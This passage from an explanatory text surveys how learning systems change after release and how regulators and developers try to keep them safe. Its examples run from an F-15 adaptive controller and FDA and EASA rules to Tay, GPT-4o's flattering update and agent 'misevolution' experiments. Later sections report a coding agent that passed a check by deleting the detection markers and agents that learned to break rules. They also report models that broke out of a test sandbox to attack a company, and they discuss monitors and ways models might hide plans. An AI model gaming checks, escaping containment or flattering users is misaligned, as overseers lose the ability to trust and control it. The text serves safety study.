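Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. The pilots generally said that the aircraft responded better in pitch, but Pilot B twice got into a rolling oscillation sustained by his corrections and the aircraft's responses to them. The network did somewhat better with a different simulated failure, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch, although that failure was milder than the simulator had predicted.

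This was a small comparison, and the pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights, with the network off both times. The pilots normally flew each failure with learning off before they flew it with learning on, so practice should have favoured the flights with learning on. They also knew whether learning was on.

The engineers could explain the oscillation because they could read the stored weights. Unlike the weights in most neural networks, each one corresponded to a particular signal, much as each bead in MENACE corresponds to a move. The engineers took the weights recorded at the end of the flight, held them constant in a model of the aircraft, then changed them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed rolling motion into the pitch control. Setting it to zero made the roll response normal but brought back some of the unwanted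 pitching. Strengthening a different weight, from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5, fixed the problem with no apparent drawback.

The learning rule hadn't made that change because its dead zone, which is meant to prevent overreaction, also kept it from correcting this fault. Formation flying mostly needs pitch corrections, and the roll errors stayed within the dead zone even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone might help, but it would also make the system more sensitive.

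Every weight stayed within its limit throughout, so the invariant held, but the aircraft still handled badly. With the same rule and frozen surface, the learner also reached different weights for the two pilots, probably because their flying gave it different data.

The flights are good evidence that engineers can contain a small learner during a careful test. The limiter worked with normal flying and occasionally cut in during aggressive flying. But a few flights can't measure rare failures. Bomben and colleagues report that the design needed a lot of tuning in the simulator, which they say contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen damage.

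### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical software usually changes more slowly. A manufacturer might want to retrain a product every few months on data from new patients, but a significant change would normally need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the agency reviews a set of future changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, became final in August 2025.

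An FDA discussion paper from 2019 used the example of software that watches patients in intensive care and raises an alarm when they become unstable. Suppose its manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan, which are the first three steps here:

1. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, such as retraining to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.
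2. It describes how it will develop, validate and release each change. This covers the data, the retraining method and the scores that a new version has to reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product.
5. For each update, the manufacturer retrains the software, runs the agreed tests and releases the new version only if it passes.

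Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new application. In the 2019 example, the retrained software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The original approval doesn't cover this because it is a new medical claim.

A plan can allow updates that are automatic or that differ between hospitals. The FDA therefore permits learning in use in principle, but only subject to limits and tests that it has already reviewed. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable, but in 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to approve such plans.

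The method resembles Gordon's rechecking of a robot's plans after each change, but it uses a statistical test instead of a proof. Its value depends on how the manufacturer sets the tests. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any update failing its test. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. Passing is also weaker evidence if the manufacturer keeps retraining until a version passes.

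### Learning assurance for aircraft

Aviation engineers traditionally trace each piece of an aircraft's software back to a written requirement. They can't do this for a network's weights, because nobody wrote a requirement for any single weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed *learning assurance* to fill this gap, and EASA lists it among the novel concepts for AI that learns from data. The agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets separate objectives for each stage:

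1. **Data.** The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the data represent them, checks the labels, and keeps the test data separate.
2. **Training process.** The applicant documents the learning algorithm and its settings, and analyses whether small changes in the training data would produce a significantly different model. The applicant also has to give a bound on the model's error on new data.
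3. **Trained model.** The applicant tests it on the separate data, and checks how it responds to slightly altered inputs and to adverse conditions.
4. **Deployed model.** Engineers often round or remove weights to fit a network onto an aircraft's computer. The applicant has to show that this hasn't spoiled the model, then test it again on the real hardware.

The second stage is unusual because it requires evidence about the learning algorithm as well as the store. McCoy and colleagues' BERT training, which produced widely varying copies, would probably have done badly here. The required error bound is also hard to provide for large networks, because the available bounds are loose. The fourth stage deals with differences between the network that was analysed and the program that runs, the kind of gap that Jia and Rinard exploited.

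The concept paper covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them, so it would not cover a network like the F-15's. EASA has since responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) says the proposal was published on 10 November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site about drones, the specifications address AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

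| | FDA change control plan | EASA learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The manufacturer describes the retraining method in advance | The applicant documents the method and analyses how sensitive it is to the data |
| Learned store | Each new version must pass tests agreed in advance | The trained model and the deployed model have separate checks |
| Learning in use | Possible within the reviewed plan | Outside the 2024 guidance |
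| Current document | Final guidance, August 2025 | Proposed specifications, November 2025 |

Both sets of documents specify what evidence companies should produce, but they contain no data on whether products approved this way fail less often. Both methods also suit products with a narrow purpose, for which someone can list the operating conditions and define a correct answer, but chatbots have no such list or definition.

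### Tay and its teachers

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote two days later that the company had stress-tested Tay and tried it with varied groups of users. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. He also mentioned XiaoIce, the company's chatbot in China, which some 40 million people were using without similar trouble. The two chatbots differed in language, platform and users, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of Tay's failure.

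Tay, which people often cite as proof of the dangers of learning in use, is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its worst messages were responses to users who typed "repeat after me". A program can repeat a sentence without learning anything. Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was, and outsiders can't tell how much Tay's store had changed. The incident does show that a company loses control of a system's inputs when it releases the system to the public. If the system learns from those inputs, hostile users can choose its training data.

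### The update that flattered people

Most chatbots since Tay have kept their weights fixed between updates, so the developer can test each new set of weights before release. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become excessively agreeable, praising bad ideas and endorsing people's doubts and anger.

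OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings have weight w, the honest answer scores 8 + 5w in total and the flattering one 6 + 9w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours flattery, although nobody has changed the main signal or the rule that adjusts the model's weights.

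The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, so it relied on the scores and released the new version. The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery, because flattery pleases people and the trial measured whether the model pleased them, which is close to what the new reward had trained it to do.

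A change control plan would have required OpenAI to declare the new reward in advance, but the agreed tests would have caught the problem only if they had covered flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when other scores are good.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, though the withdrawal is also a matter of public record. The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the cause is plausible but unproven.

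### Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Some agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, and some write new tools. These notes and tools are also part of the learned store, so such an agent is a continuing learner even if the model's weights never change and its developer describes the model as frozen.

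In 2025 Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues measured how this kind of learning affects safety, and called the harmful cases *misevolution*. In one experiment, an agent built on a large Qwen coding model accumulated a memory of ordinary programming tasks. In another, a program repeatedly rearranged the steps that a smaller Qwen model followed to improve its coding scores. The researchers tested each system with requests for malicious code before and after these changes.

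| What changed | Refused before | Refused after | Wrote harmful code before | Wrote harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past tasks | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Sequence of steps | 46.3% | 6.3% | 53.1% | 83.8% |

The first agent's memory held records of helping with code, and nobody had added anything malicious. The agent seems to have taken these records as a guide to what it should do next. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9% and cut harmful code to 13.1%, which recovered only part of the loss.

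Ratings can mislead an agent in a similar way. In one example, a customer-service agent remembers that refunds earned high ratings and starts giving refunds that nobody asked for. Agents that wrote and reused tools behaved unsafely in about 65.5% of the tests designed to expose such behavior. For instance, a tool that creates a public link to a file may be harmless in one task but leak confidential data in another.

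These experiments are better evidence about cause than Tay or GPT-4o, because the researchers compared the same system before and after a known change. The rates come from particular models on tests that the researchers built to find failures, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. The before-and-after figures also don't show how much of the first drop came from the memory's content and how much from the longer prompt.

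In experiments also from 2025, Siwei Han and colleagues studied agents that could gain by breaking a rule. Agents that had been following the rule tended to abandon it as they accumulated experience of successful violations. In groups, these violations spread from one agent to another.

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same year. It rewrites the code that turns a fixed language model into a coding agent, tests each new version and builds on the useful ones. Its score on a set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers also asked it to fix a fault in which the agent claimed to have used tools that it hadn't. One version got a perfect score on this task by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect false claims.

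This is a single case, and the researchers noticed it because they kept a record of every change. It matters because people usually write the inference procedure and can check it once. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system learns part of that procedure, so an assessor has to check it again after every change, along with any parts of the tests the system can alter.

### Assessing the training run itself

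Tay and the GPT-4o update caused trouble after release, but in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A model can evidently do damage before anyone decides to release it, and a review of the finished model comes too late to prevent that.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" rather than demanding them, and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those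 for aviation or nuclear power.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development. Arguing that a training run is safe is harder than arguing that a finished model is safe. Every update produces a new store of learned knowledge, so the argument has to cover stores that will exist only if the run goes ahead.

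The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines. To control what a model learns from, developers should review the training tasks and penalise models that exploit flaws in them. They should also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. To monitor the learned knowledge as it develops, developers should measure how often the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

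The remaining safeguards work from outside the model, like the F-15's limiter. The model trains in a sandbox, a monitor watches its actions and can pause the run, and storage that nobody can overwrite keeps a record of what it did. Unlike the aircraft's network, which could never learn to get around its limiter, a language model may get better at escaping as training goes on. OpenAI suggests using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and find its weaknesses. This is a sensible test, but it measures the abilities of an earlier version, and a later one may find a new way out.

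The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and was monitoring all internal use of models with tools.

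These are a company's statements about itself, and they don't include the safety cases. A written argument for continuing a run protects people only if someone with the power to stop the run is willing to reject the argument. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, gives some reason for caution. It describes two employees who warned executives, months before the July attack, that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees said the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet release dates. A spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously.

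In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good list and far better than current practice. But he doubted that following all of them would be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about relying on lists of risks. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a run. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers.

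OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a trigger for such reviews. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The levels would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.
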